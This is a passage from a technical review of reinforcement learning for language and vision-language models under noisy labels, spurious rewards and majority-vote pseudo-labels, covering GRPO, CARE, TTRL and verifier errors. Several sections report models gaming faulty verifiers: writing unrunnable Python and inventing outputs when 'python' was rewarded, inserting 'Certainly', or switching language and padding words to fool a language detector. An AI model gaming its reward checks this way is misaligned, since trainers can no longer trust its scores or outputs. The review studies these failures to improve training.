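Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% of the time when it didn't. Training with random or wrong-label rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without training, while the same opening lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models. The habit doesn't explain the whole gain, because the model still improved as much on MATH-500 when Shao and colleagues withheld the wrong-label reward from any answer that contained Python.

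A random reward favors no particular answer, so something else must strengthen the habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which removes the incentive to raise or lower a word's probability further once an update has moved it 20% in that direction. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a word with a probability of 0.5 can reach either limit, 0.4 or 0.6, but a word with a probability of 0.85 can reach only its lower limit of 0.68, because its upper limit of 1.02 is above 1. Below the lower limit, clipping removes the downward pushes and leaves the upward ones, so on balance it makes likely words even likelier.

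Experiments on clipping have given conflicting results. Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain from random rewards once they turned clipping off. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. In their measurements, clipping never took effect more than 0.2% of the time in this model. Both teams saw large differences between repeated runs, so neither result is conclusive.

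Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had already seen MATH-500. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, the figure was zero for both. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its results. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation with an analysis of the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall.

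Chen and colleagues reply that contamination can't be the full story, because random rewards also helped a stronger Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. In one run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down. But they acknowledge that this model's predecessors show contamination on MATH-500 too. They propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most rollouts are right. If $n_c$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the average damage, measured as advantage lost by the correct rollouts before dividing by the standard deviation, is

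$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With five correct rollouts out of eight, the damage is 1.875, the same as the total those five rollouts would have received under correct rewards ($5 \times 0.375$, own arithmetic). The damage therefore cancels the whole signal on average, for strong and weak models alike. The formula can explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but not why they rise.

### Wrong labels that were right

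Wrong labels differ from random rewards because they consistently favor one answer. Shao and colleagues suggested that many of their wrong labels were close to the truth and so rewarded mostly sound reasoning. Zhu and Kang found a simpler cause when they read 20 of these labels and judged eight to be correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset stored only one. In others, the checking software had failed to recognize the same answer written in a different form.

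The researchers then checked every supposedly wrong label in the set. GPT-5 Pro listed all valid answers to each problem, a program compared the label with that list, and GPT-5 judged the labels that the program had not matched. The researchers inspected samples by hand and revised the judge's instructions until they found no mistakes in a fresh sample of 100. The procedure removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. If GPT-5 Pro listed a wrong answer as valid and a label matched it, the procedure removed that problem unnecessarily, but such mistakes could not put right labels back into the set.

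When Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining labels, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean labels, 10.0 points lower on the AIME competitions, and 8.5 points lower on the AMC. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of only 5 points on MATH-500.

The two studies used different training settings, so the removed labels may not explain the whole change. For example, Zhu and Kang's learning rate was ten times the one Chen and colleagues used when following Shao and colleagues' configuration. The comparison with the format reward is more convincing because each team ran it under its own settings. Wrong labels beat the format reward by 10.3 points in the original experiment but did no better after the re-check. Training on the labels before and after filtering, with everything else fixed, would show how much the 16.4% mattered.

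### What the wrong labels did to the model

Zhu and Kang found no noise rate low enough to be harmless. Compared with training on clean labels, the average score across the benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Even with every label wrong, the model scored higher than before training when it had one attempt at each problem.

Zhu and Kang measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For $k$ above one, the model trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model, while training on clean labels raised the score. Wrong labels made the model slightly more likely to succeed on the first attempt but reduced the range of problems it could solve with several attempts.

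The answers of the model trained on noisy labels were also 5.2% to 23.9% shorter than with clean training. On AIME problems, their average length fell from 1,343 tokens to 932. Policy entropy was 9% lower on average, so the model was settling on its answers sooner. Its average training reward was about two and a half times as high as with clean labels, so a trainer who watched only the reward would have thought the noisy run was going better. Higher reward is expected when the labels are answers the model already favors, and Zhu and Kang call the process a "confirmation bias loop".

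Random labels did more damage. Zhu and Kang replaced each answer with a random whole number between 1 and 1,000, and stopped the run early because accuracy was collapsing. By then, accuracy was 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

This is surprising, because a random number is usually an inactive label. J is close to zero here, as it is with random rewards, which raised the same model's score by 21.4 points. Group normalization may partly explain the result. If one rollout in a group of 16 matches the random number, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, so training strongly reinforces a wrong answer that matched by chance. The high learning rate and the lack of a KL penalty could have amplified these updates. Xu and colleagues' model likewise lost accuracy on pet breeds when every label was random and there was no KL penalty.

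### Five improved algorithms

Zhu and Kang next asked whether a better algorithm could make up for the errors. They made half the labels wrong and compared plain GRPO with five alternatives:

- Dr. GRPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation.
- TIS corrects for differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them, and skips groups with equal rewards.
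- DAPO also skips those groups, and it lets probabilities rise further than they can fall in one update.
- SAPO adjusts the clipping to the advantage.
- The forward correction is the method of Cai and colleagues, which Zhu and Kang supplied with the true noise rate.

None of the five methods beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all of them finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with clean labels. They did not improve pass@k either. The 2-point test is strict, since a method that helped a lot on one benchmark and little on another would fail it. But the accuracy curves overlapped throughout training, so the test probably did not miss a large benefit.

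With half the labels wrong, the forward correction gives a weight of +0.5 to each accepted rollout and −0.5 to each rejected one. It fails because it assumes that a right answer has an even chance of being accepted each time, so that its weights average out to zero. But on the mug question with the wrong label B, every rollout that correctly answers A gets −0.5 and every rollout that answers B gets +0.5, no matter how many rollouts the model produces.

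TIS and DAPO skip groups with equal rewards, which discards inactive wrong labels. This helps little here because the model's answers often match the wrong labels.

### Human errors in database queries

To test with errors made by people, Zhu and Kang used Text2SQL, a task in which a model translates a question into an SQL database query. They drew 600 examples from the training set of BIRD, a widely used dataset. One researcher proposed corrections to each example and another checked them independently. They corrected 372 examples (62%).

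They trained five models, ranging from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original 600 examples or the corrected version. A query earned a reward of 1 if it returned the same result from the database as the stored query. They tested the models on 498 questions, 161 of which another team had already corrected, to keep errors in the test from distorting the comparison.

All five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original labels. The test had 498 questions, so the standard error of a difference between two scores is at most about 3 points if the scores are independent (own arithmetic). The smallest gap would be weak evidence alone, but five gaps in the same direction are much stronger evidence. The forward correction again gave no consistent benefit, and it made GPT-OSS-120B significantly worse than plain GRPO did.

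This comparison is cleaner than the *TimeLens* retraining, which replaced the queries and events as well as the times. Some of the gain could still come from the corrected examples and the corrected test resolving ambiguous questions in similar ways. The 62% is probably higher than the share of harmful rewards, because a faulty query can return the right result on a particular database. Even so, the human annotators' mistakes harmed larger models too.

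### Limits of the evidence

None of these experiments used images. The synthetic experiments used a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose unusual response to poor rewards had started the dispute. Contamination is less of a concern in the comparison with clean labels because two of the five benchmarks were released after the model's last update.

The choice of wrong labels matters more. All of them were the model's own mistakes, so they were active and matched answers it was already likely to produce. A human annotator's mistakes would usually overlap less with the model's. The experiment therefore applies better to training on labels from the same model or a similar one, such as when a vision-language model annotates its own training images. The Text2SQL experiment avoids this limitation but is also restricted to text.

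Other researchers reply that moderate noise does little harm. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of problems, the model's score on MATH-500 fell by only 3.8 points, and Plesner and colleagues found a drop of 0.6 points at 20% noise. Zhu and Kang object that Lv and colleagues applied errors at random, while a real verifier compares every answer with the same fixed label. This objection is only partly fair, because Lv and colleagues reversed all the rewards for a problem together. But reversal rewards every wrong answer, while a wrong label rewards only one, which in Zhu and Kang's data was the answer the model gave most often. Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to this difference in the kind of error.

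### The price of cleaning

Zhu and Kang's figures partly support the reply. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points at 10% noise and 9.8 points at 100%, or between 0.10 and 0.15 points for each percentage point of wrong labels (own arithmetic). If the same rate held for images, reducing the share of wrong labels from 24% to 5% would raise accuracy by about two or three points.

Cleaning sometimes helps even less. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. Sampling 16 programs for each problem was enough to predict where the faults would matter, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the undeserved rewards. Checking the most suspect labels first could therefore save a lot of work.

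Zhu and Kang's automatic check would not be enough on its own to clean a training set. They designed it to keep only wrong labels, so discarding some wrong labels by mistake was acceptable. Cleaning a training set means keeping only right labels, and a wrong answer from GPT-5 Pro could put a false label into the data. For the 600 database questions, Zhu and Kang relied on two people per example instead.

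Only a small number of labels may need this care. *TimeLens* uses roughly 2,500 examples in its final training. At the average video length in its test sets, watching the video for each example twice would take about 140 hours (own arithmetic), compared with more than 5,500 hours for all 100,000 annotations. The trainer would have to check somewhat more than 2,500 examples, since some that look hard become easy once their labels are right. But a difficulty filter tends to select examples with wrong labels, so checking after the filter would focus the annotators' time where errors are most common.

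## The view that training can manage with few or no human labels

If a training run needs only about 2,500 checked labels, it might work with a handful or even none. Researchers have tried replacing a large labelled set with the model's own majority answers, puzzles whose answers a program supplies, or a very small number of checked examples.

### The majority answer as the label

Yang and colleagues used majority answers to repair existing labels. *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses them to train on unlabeled questions. Its method, MM-UPT, takes the most common answer among the rollouts as the pseudo-label, then runs ordinary GRPO as if that label were correct.

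They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three collections of visual mathematics questions, which include geometry diagrams and charts, both without the stored answers and, for comparison, with them. The table gives the average score on four visual mathematics benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 49.5. In the last column, the model also wrote the questions, from the images alone.

| Source of images | True labels | Majority answers | Majority answers, model's own questions |
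|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 53.2 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GeoQA | 51.7 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| MMR1 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 52.2 |

On average, training on majority answers produced 83% of the gain from training on true labels (own calculation). Questions the model wrote worked about as well as human-written ones, although some of the model's questions contained hallucinated details. MM-UPT also raised the average scores of three other vision-language models by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

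The pseudo-labels may not account for all of the improvement. Shao and colleagues raised a Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points with random rewards, and the main comparison here has no random-reward control. But another experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that the quality of the pseudo-labels does matter. When they used MM-UPT to train the model on ThinkLite-11K, a set of questions it rarely answers correctly, its average score fell from 49.5 to 44.1, and its scores fell on all four benchmarks.

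Like label refinement, majority voting amplifies mistakes on questions the model usually gets wrong, so majority answers are least reliable on the difficult questions for which trainers most need checked labels. Wei and colleagues recommend using MM-UPT to refine a model after supervised training, not to replace that training.

### Right rewards from wrong pseudo-labels

Wrong pseudo-labels do less damage than one might expect, because most of the rewards based on them can still be right. Gupta and Joshi report that in TTRL, an earlier method that trains text models on majority answers, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

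For example, suppose there are three questions with eight rollouts each. On the first, five rollouts agree on the right answer, so the pseudo-label and all eight rewards are correct. On each of the other two, the model is guessing. Two rollouts agree on a wrong answer, and the other six give six different wrong answers. The pseudo-label is therefore wrong and the two matching rollouts are wrongly rewarded, but the other six correctly get no reward. Across the three questions, one of the three pseudo-labels is correct, while 20 of the 24 rewards (83%) are.

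The TTRL figures imply that about 87% of rewards were right even on questions with a wrong pseudo-label (own arithmetic). This accuracy depends on the questions having many possible answers. On a yes/no question, every reward is wrong if the majority answer is wrong.

The share of correct rewards also overstates the quality of the training signal. On each of the two questions where the majority answer is wrong, GRPO gives the two rewarded guesses an advantage of +1.73 each, compared with +0.77 for each of the five right answers. Wrong answers therefore receive 64% of the positive advantage in this example (own arithmetic). The immediate harm is small because the model had no right answer to lose on those two questions, but it becomes more likely to repeat its guesses. A wrong majority answer is also always an active label, since the model has just produced it.

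According to Gupta and Joshi, TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2. They warn that the model may have seen AIME 2024 in training, so the gain may overstate how much a model can learn from majority answers. Average scores can also hide losses. In another study they cite, label-free training left average accuracy flat or higher, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on only 0.7%.

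### Puzzles made from the image

Xie, Tonioni and colleagues (2026), in *SSL-R1*, take the answer from the image itself. A program alters a photograph in a known way, and the model has to work out what changed. There are five kinds of puzzle:

- Rotation: the model sees a photograph and a turned copy, and gives the angle in steps of 90 degrees.
- Similarity: the model chooses which of four crops comes from the same photograph as a reference crop, after the program has changed details such as color and sharpness.
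- Inpainting: the program hides half of the photograph, and the model chooses which of four pieces fills the gap.
- Ordering: the program cuts the photograph into nine patches and shuffles them, and the model gives the original order.
- Correspondence: the program marks six points on a photograph, and the model finds the same points on a distorted copy.

The first three puzzles have all-or-nothing rewards. For ordering and correspondence, the reward is the share of items the model places correctly. The untrained three-billion-parameter model never got all nine patches right, so an all-or-nothing reward would have given it nothing to learn from.

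Xie and colleagues made 591,000 puzzles from 118,000 COCO photographs without using the dataset's annotations. They used them to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO, then tested the models on 13 benchmarks of detailed perception, spatial understanding and matching captions to images. The average score rose by 3.44 points to 58.3 for the three-billion-parameter model and by 3.84 points to 62.8 for the seven-billion-parameter model.

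Each puzzle also helped on its own, with gains from 1.5 points for inpainting to 2.1 for correspondence. Gains varied across benchmarks. With all five puzzles, the smaller model gained 9.8 points on a test of judging depth but only 0.4 on a test of describing where objects are. Harder versions of the puzzles usually helped more, though rotation in 45-degree steps helped less than in 90-degree steps.

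Other teams used labelled data to train three models from the same seven-billion-parameter model, and these averaged only 58.5 to 60.2 on these benchmarks. But their training focused on reasoning, and the benchmarks mostly test perception. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on human-labelled questions about the same COCO photographs.

A few of the puzzles' labels are also faulty. If two patches show clear blue sky, the model can't tell which goes where, and a sensible answer may lose part of its reward. The more serious limit is that puzzles improve how the model examines an image but don't teach it names and conventions, which still have to come from people or text. For example, a rotated photograph of a dog can help the model see which way up the dog is, but it can't teach the model what the breed is called.

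### Eight checked examples

Rahman and colleagues kept the true labels but trained text models on as few as eight problems, repeating them to fill each batch. The table shows how much accuracy on MATH-500 rose before the training reward saturated. They define saturation as the first step at which the reward reaches 99% of its maximum for the run.

| Model | Eight problems from | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 |
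|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 170 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 161 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graphs | 150 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 55 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Science | 61 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Graphs | 29 | 9.1 |

Most of the improvement came before saturation. At the step where the eight-problem run saturated, a run with 2,048 mathematics problems was doing no better on mathematics, although the larger run could still improve afterwards. Llama models needed at least 512 problems to learn much that carried over to new problems.

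Rahman and colleagues explain the difference by how fast the reward saturates. A model whose reward rises slowly is still finding better ways to reason, which also work on other problems, whereas one whose reward rises quickly has memorised the answers, so GRPO can improve it little further.

The table also suggests that the models learned little from the eight labels themselves. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on eight science problems raised its mathematics score as much as training it on eight mathematics problems did. The mathematics problems also raised its score on a difficult science test by 7.0 points, slightly more than the 6.4 points from the science problems. The training probably brought out skills that the model already had.

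The experiment also needed more than eight labels. Before choosing the problems, Rahman and colleagues had each model try every candidate 16 times and kept only those it solved between one and 15 times, which requires a label for every candidate.

The same study tested wrong labels, each of which was the model's own most common mistake. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most combinations of model and subject scored close to where they did with clean labels. The combinations that had saturated fastest with clean labels were generally the least tolerant of wrong ones.

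The researchers also trained models without labels, using 1,024 problems and two kinds of reward that need no reference answer. The first, majority voting, helped only the models specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. The second, self-certainty, is higher when the model is more confident about each next word, and it led to collapse in every setting.

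The extra preparation that helped a Llama model learn from noisy rewards also let it learn from eight examples and from majority votes. But that preparation included worked solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems, selected for their correct final answers, so the model still depended on tens of thousands of checked answers.

### Why label-free gains end

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement can only strengthen preferences it already has. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives its majority answer to a question, and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. If training rewarded that answer until the reward and the penalty balanced, the probability would become

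$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 40% rises to 64%. If the updated model then serves as the new reference, the probability rises to 83% after a second round and 93% after a third (own arithmetic). A real update moves the probability only part of this distance each time, but in the same direction. The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is right.

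The formula explains why the model becomes more certain, but not why its accuracy collapses. If the majority answer to each question never changed, accuracy would end at the share of questions whose initial majority answer was right, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single attempt before training. For accuracy to collapse, majority answers that were right must become wrong, and He and colleagues assume in their proof that this does not happen.

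In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell steadily before the model's scores dropped. When they removed the wrong pseudo-labels from training, the scores stayed stable. Reinforcing a wrong answer to one question seems to affect how the model answers others, so its majority answers become worse labels.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority voting. At first the model did as well as one trained with true labels, or slightly better. Then its accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. They tried different sampling temperatures, batch sizes, KL penalties and numbers of rollouts, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

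Four other rewards based on the model's confidence also failed, in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made the answers too short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy made the model repeat itself, since repeated words are easy to predict.

The model did not collapse within 600 steps when trained on 128 problems or fewer, but it did with 512 or more. He et al. suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing much else. They even saw gains on two mathematics competitions after training on 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong. Small-scale training therefore looks safe, but such gains are weak evidence that the pseudo-labels taught the model anything.

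They also found that, across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting gained more from ordinary training with true labels. A short label-free run could therefore help a trainer choose a model before paying for annotations.

All of these experiments used text. Wei and colleagues' vision-language model was still improving when its training on MMR1 ended. Collapse may be less likely with images, or the run may have been too short for it to occur.

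He and colleagues see more promise in rewards that come from outside the model, such as from running a program or checking a proof, because the checker doesn't get worse as the model changes. The visual puzzles provide this kind of reward. A program can easily rotate an image and record the angle, which stays correct even if the model becomes confident in a wrong one.

### Self-training on product photographs

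Kulkarni (2025), in *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, found that a vision-language model can lose accuracy by learning from its own majority answers. The task was to identify features of products in an online shop, such as the pattern on a suitcase. Qwen2.5-VL-3B first learned from 627 labels written by GPT-4o-mini and reached 75.1% accuracy on a manually checked test set.

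The model then answered each question about unlabelled products seven times. Kulkarni fine-tuned the model on the responses that gave the majority answer whenever more than half agreed, then repeated the process with the updated model. Accuracy rose to 78.5% with 1,000 products but fell to 66.5% with 5,000.

Kulkarni also used the same kind of pseudo-label with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. In each pair, one response matched the majority and the other did not. Accuracy rose to 85.7% and kept rising as Kulkarni added more products.

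One likely reason for the difference is that a DPO pair requires two responses with different answers. If all seven responses agree, the question produces no pair and the model learns nothing from it, much as GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. Fine-tuning trains on the unanimous answers with full weight, including the wrong ones. The drop in accuracy is therefore stronger evidence against fine-tuning on majority answers than against using them as rewards.

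### Buying labels for some questions

Between labelling everything and labelling nothing, a trainer could buy labels only for the questions where they would change the most. Wang and colleagues measure this by comparing the advantages that the rollouts would receive from the majority answer and from the true label. They call the distance between the two sets of advantages the corrective advantage gap:

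$$s = \sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - \tilde A_i)^2}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$ under the true label and $\tilde A_i$ is its advantage under the pseudo-label. If the majority answer is right, the gap is zero and buying a label would waste money. Suppose the model counts four mugs in seven of eight rollouts and correctly counts three in the other. Under the majority label, the seven wrong rollouts each get an advantage of +0.38 and the right one gets −2.65. The true label exactly reverses these signs, so the gap is 5.66, the largest possible with eight rollouts. If the eighth answer were also wrong, say two mugs, every rollout would have an advantage of zero under the true label, and the gap would be 2.83 (own arithmetic). A label is therefore most valuable when the model sometimes gives the right answer but usually gives a wrong one.

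A trainer needs the true label to calculate the gap, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts the gap instead. One small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right from the model's internal activations, the spread of its answers and the length of its responses. CARE keeps the most reliable majority answers as pseudo-labels. For the other questions, a second classifier predicts the gap, and the trainer requests labels for those with the largest predicted gaps. CARE leaves the remaining questions out of that update. Both classifiers learn from the labels collected so far.

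Wang and colleagues obtained labels for 20% of the questions in each batch. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority answers only (TTRL) | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true labels, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true labels, chosen by true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
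| 20% true labels, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true labels | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE prevented the collapse and, by this report's calculation, achieved 85% to 95% of the gain from labelling everything. Labelling randomly chosen questions did not prevent the collapse and was hardly better than using no labels. The other 80% of questions kept their majority answers, and enough of those were wrong to make the run fail.

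CARE's advantage comes partly from choosing better questions and partly from dropping doubtful majority answers. It beat even a method that chose questions by the true gap, because that method kept the majority answers for all the other questions. The competing methods also improved when Wang and colleagues trained them only on purchased labels. A trainer with a small budget might therefore gain a lot by discarding unreliable pseudo-labels before trying anything more elaborate.

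The 20% figure may also understate how many labels are needed, because the limit applies to each batch and training passed through the data twice. If the second pass selected different problems, the trainer could end up buying labels for as many as 40% of the dataset. A related method, *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026), aims to reduce the work of estimating a question's difficulty. It uses the model's uncertainty in a single rollout, without a label or repeated attempts.

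Wang and colleagues tested CARE on mathematics and logic problems, and images could make it harder to choose which examples need a true label. When seven of eight rollouts mistake a sugar bowl for a mug, the true label is as valuable as it can be, but the near-agreement makes the majority answer look reliable. CARE would then keep the wrong answer as a pseudo-label unless it detected the mistake from the model's internal activations or the length of its responses.

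## Do real annotation errors behave like random noise?

The experiments that support tolerating wrong labels mostly used scattered errors, such as the random boxes and breeds that Xu and colleagues used and the mathematics rewards that Lv and colleagues reversed. Zhu and Kang instead used wrong labels that the model already favored, and the case for cleaning labels comes mostly from patterned errors like these. A trainer can probably leave many of the annotators' mistakes in place if they are scattered, but even a few could do a lot of damage if they follow a pattern that the model can learn.

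### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. A verifier that misjudges one answer in five, regardless of the question or the wording, makes random errors. An error is systematic if it also depends on the question or the response, as when a verifier rejects right answers written in a certain format. A model can learn to avoid that format, but it can't avoid random errors. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the model produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

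Under this definition, even a wrong label chosen at random causes systematic errors, because it rejects every right answer to its question and rewards one particular wrong answer. But wrong labels chosen at random follow no shared pattern. If the mug question has the wrong label B and a question about chairs has the wrong label D, the model can memorise both, but no general rule earns both rewards. If an annotator counted every sugar bowl as a mug, the model can earn the rewards by doing the same, and it can apply that rule to new photographs.

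### Three outcomes in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers can be checked exactly. They used DAPO for 500 steps, with four rollouts per question. No question appeared twice, so the models could not memorise individual wrong rewards. The researchers added one kind of error to the verifier at a time, then tested the models on 500 new questions with a perfect verifier.

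| Error during training | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common formula notation | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
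| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The experiments had three outcomes. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up with similar accuracy. In a plateau, it stops improving too early. In a collapse, its accuracy falls, sometimes almost to zero. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delays, while systematic false positives caused plateaus or collapse. The pattern held across three random seeds and in a larger model, OLMo3-32B. But a delay can still matter when training time is limited. After 500 steps, OLMo was 13.5 points behind when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers.

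In an extreme case of false negatives, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, which fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that rejecting equally good clicks did little harm in training.

Accepting near misses caused a plateau because almost every rollout soon earned a reward, leaving GRPO no reward differences to learn from. Egashira and colleagues then accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of rewarded wrong answers, but the results got worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that one-sided errors push the model to overestimate or underestimate. The verifier with the lower initial error rate was thus the worse one for training.

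### Why "python" was worse than "Certainly"

When the verifier rewarded "Certainly", Qwen put the word at the start of solutions that were mostly correct. When it rewarded "python", Qwen wrote code it could not run and made up the output, in one example giving −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage:

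$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger $t$, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage response $i$ would have under a perfect verifier. The value is positive if responses containing the trigger are correct more often than other responses.

About 60 more models were trained, each with a different three-word trigger. The triggers "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, at −0.13 and −0.14, but the untrained model used "reason step by" in 12.8% of its responses and "let me verify" in only 5.9%. Rewarding "reason step by" made the model repeat its instructions instead of answering, and its accuracy fell to 2%. Rewarding "let me verify" had little effect, and accuracy reached 89%. With "to the result", a trigger that often accompanied correct work, accuracy plateaued at 68%.

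A trigger that never appears in the rollouts has no effect, like an inactive wrong label. When the researchers repeated the "python" test with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote the word during training and learned almost normally. But rewarding near misses harmed this model more than the others. Its accuracy eventually fell at every tolerance they tried except the tightest, 0.01%. They suggest this is because the model could already produce nearly correct answers. Many vision-language models also start reinforcement learning with some skill at the task, so rewards for near misses could particularly harm them.

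The researchers also tried rewarding the trigger only some of the time. When wrong answers containing "python" received a reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training was close to normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses the rewards of a perfect verifier, so it does not depend on how often the faulty verifier rewards the trigger. A simpler explanation is that, at 50%, a wrong answer with the trigger earned 0.5 on average, while a right answer always earned 1. Once the model could solve more than half of the sums, trying to solve them earned more reward on average than giving a wrong answer with the trigger.

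Runs that would have plateaued also improved eventually when a perfect verifier was used in one step out of ten, but preventing collapse required using it in every second step. If this also holds for images, a small set of checked labels could offset mild errors but not the most exploitable ones.

### The evidence from 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi searched for studies published up to September 2026 and conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. They think this explains most of the apparent conflict between earlier results, including Zhu and Kang's dispute with the researchers who reversed rewards at random. El Mansouri and colleagues found large losses even from random errors, but they used a fixed training budget, a KL penalty and no clipping, all of which can turn slower learning into lower final accuracy.

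The survey also reports that verifier errors can depend heavily on the question. In one study, a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The study did not involve reinforcement learning, but it shows that a verifier's average error rate can understate how often it errs on hard questions.

Gupta and Joshi classify Zhu and Kang's wrong labels as systematic but not exploitable. The labels differ from question to question, so no single rule earns the reward. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of wrong labels grew, without the sudden collapse that "python" caused. An annotation habit could be more dangerous than these labels because one rule would earn a reward on many questions.

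The average error rate may be a poor guide, but how often a learnable pattern earns a reward matters a great deal, which qualifies the claim that structure matters more than rate. In the "python" experiment, rewarding the same trigger 50% of the time instead of 100% turned a collapse into nearly normal training.

The evidence is also narrow. The studies rely almost entirely on Qwen models and mostly use mathematical tasks. Few of the models have more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run. The survey takes its distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, whose only task was arithmetic. It relies on Xu and colleagues for corrupted image labels.

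### Simulated and real errors in images

On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a button of 100 by 40 pixels covers about 0.2% of the area. If 0.2% of the model's clicks landed in one of Xu and colleagues' random boxes, only 1.6% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a rewarded mistake. But if an annotator mistakenly boxes a neighbouring button that the model clicks one time in ten, 57% of groups would contain one (own arithmetic).

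The table compares the simulated errors with some that annotators might make. The last column is a prediction based on how GRPO works, not a measurement.

| Label error | Wrong answer that earns a reward | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Box at a random place | A click on an unrelated area | Rarely |
| Slightly loose box | A click just outside the target | Sometimes |
| Box around a neighbouring button | A click on that button | Often, if the buttons are similar |
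| Random breed | An unrelated breed | Rarely |
| Confusable breed | A breed that looks similar | Often |
| One reading of an ambiguous question | An answer that fits only that reading | Often |

The effect of label noise depends on which wrong labels annotators give. If they sometimes confuse Birman and Ragdoll cats, and the model's only mistake on these cats is the same confusion, J reaches zero at 50% noise, a far lower rate than if the wrong labels were random breeds.

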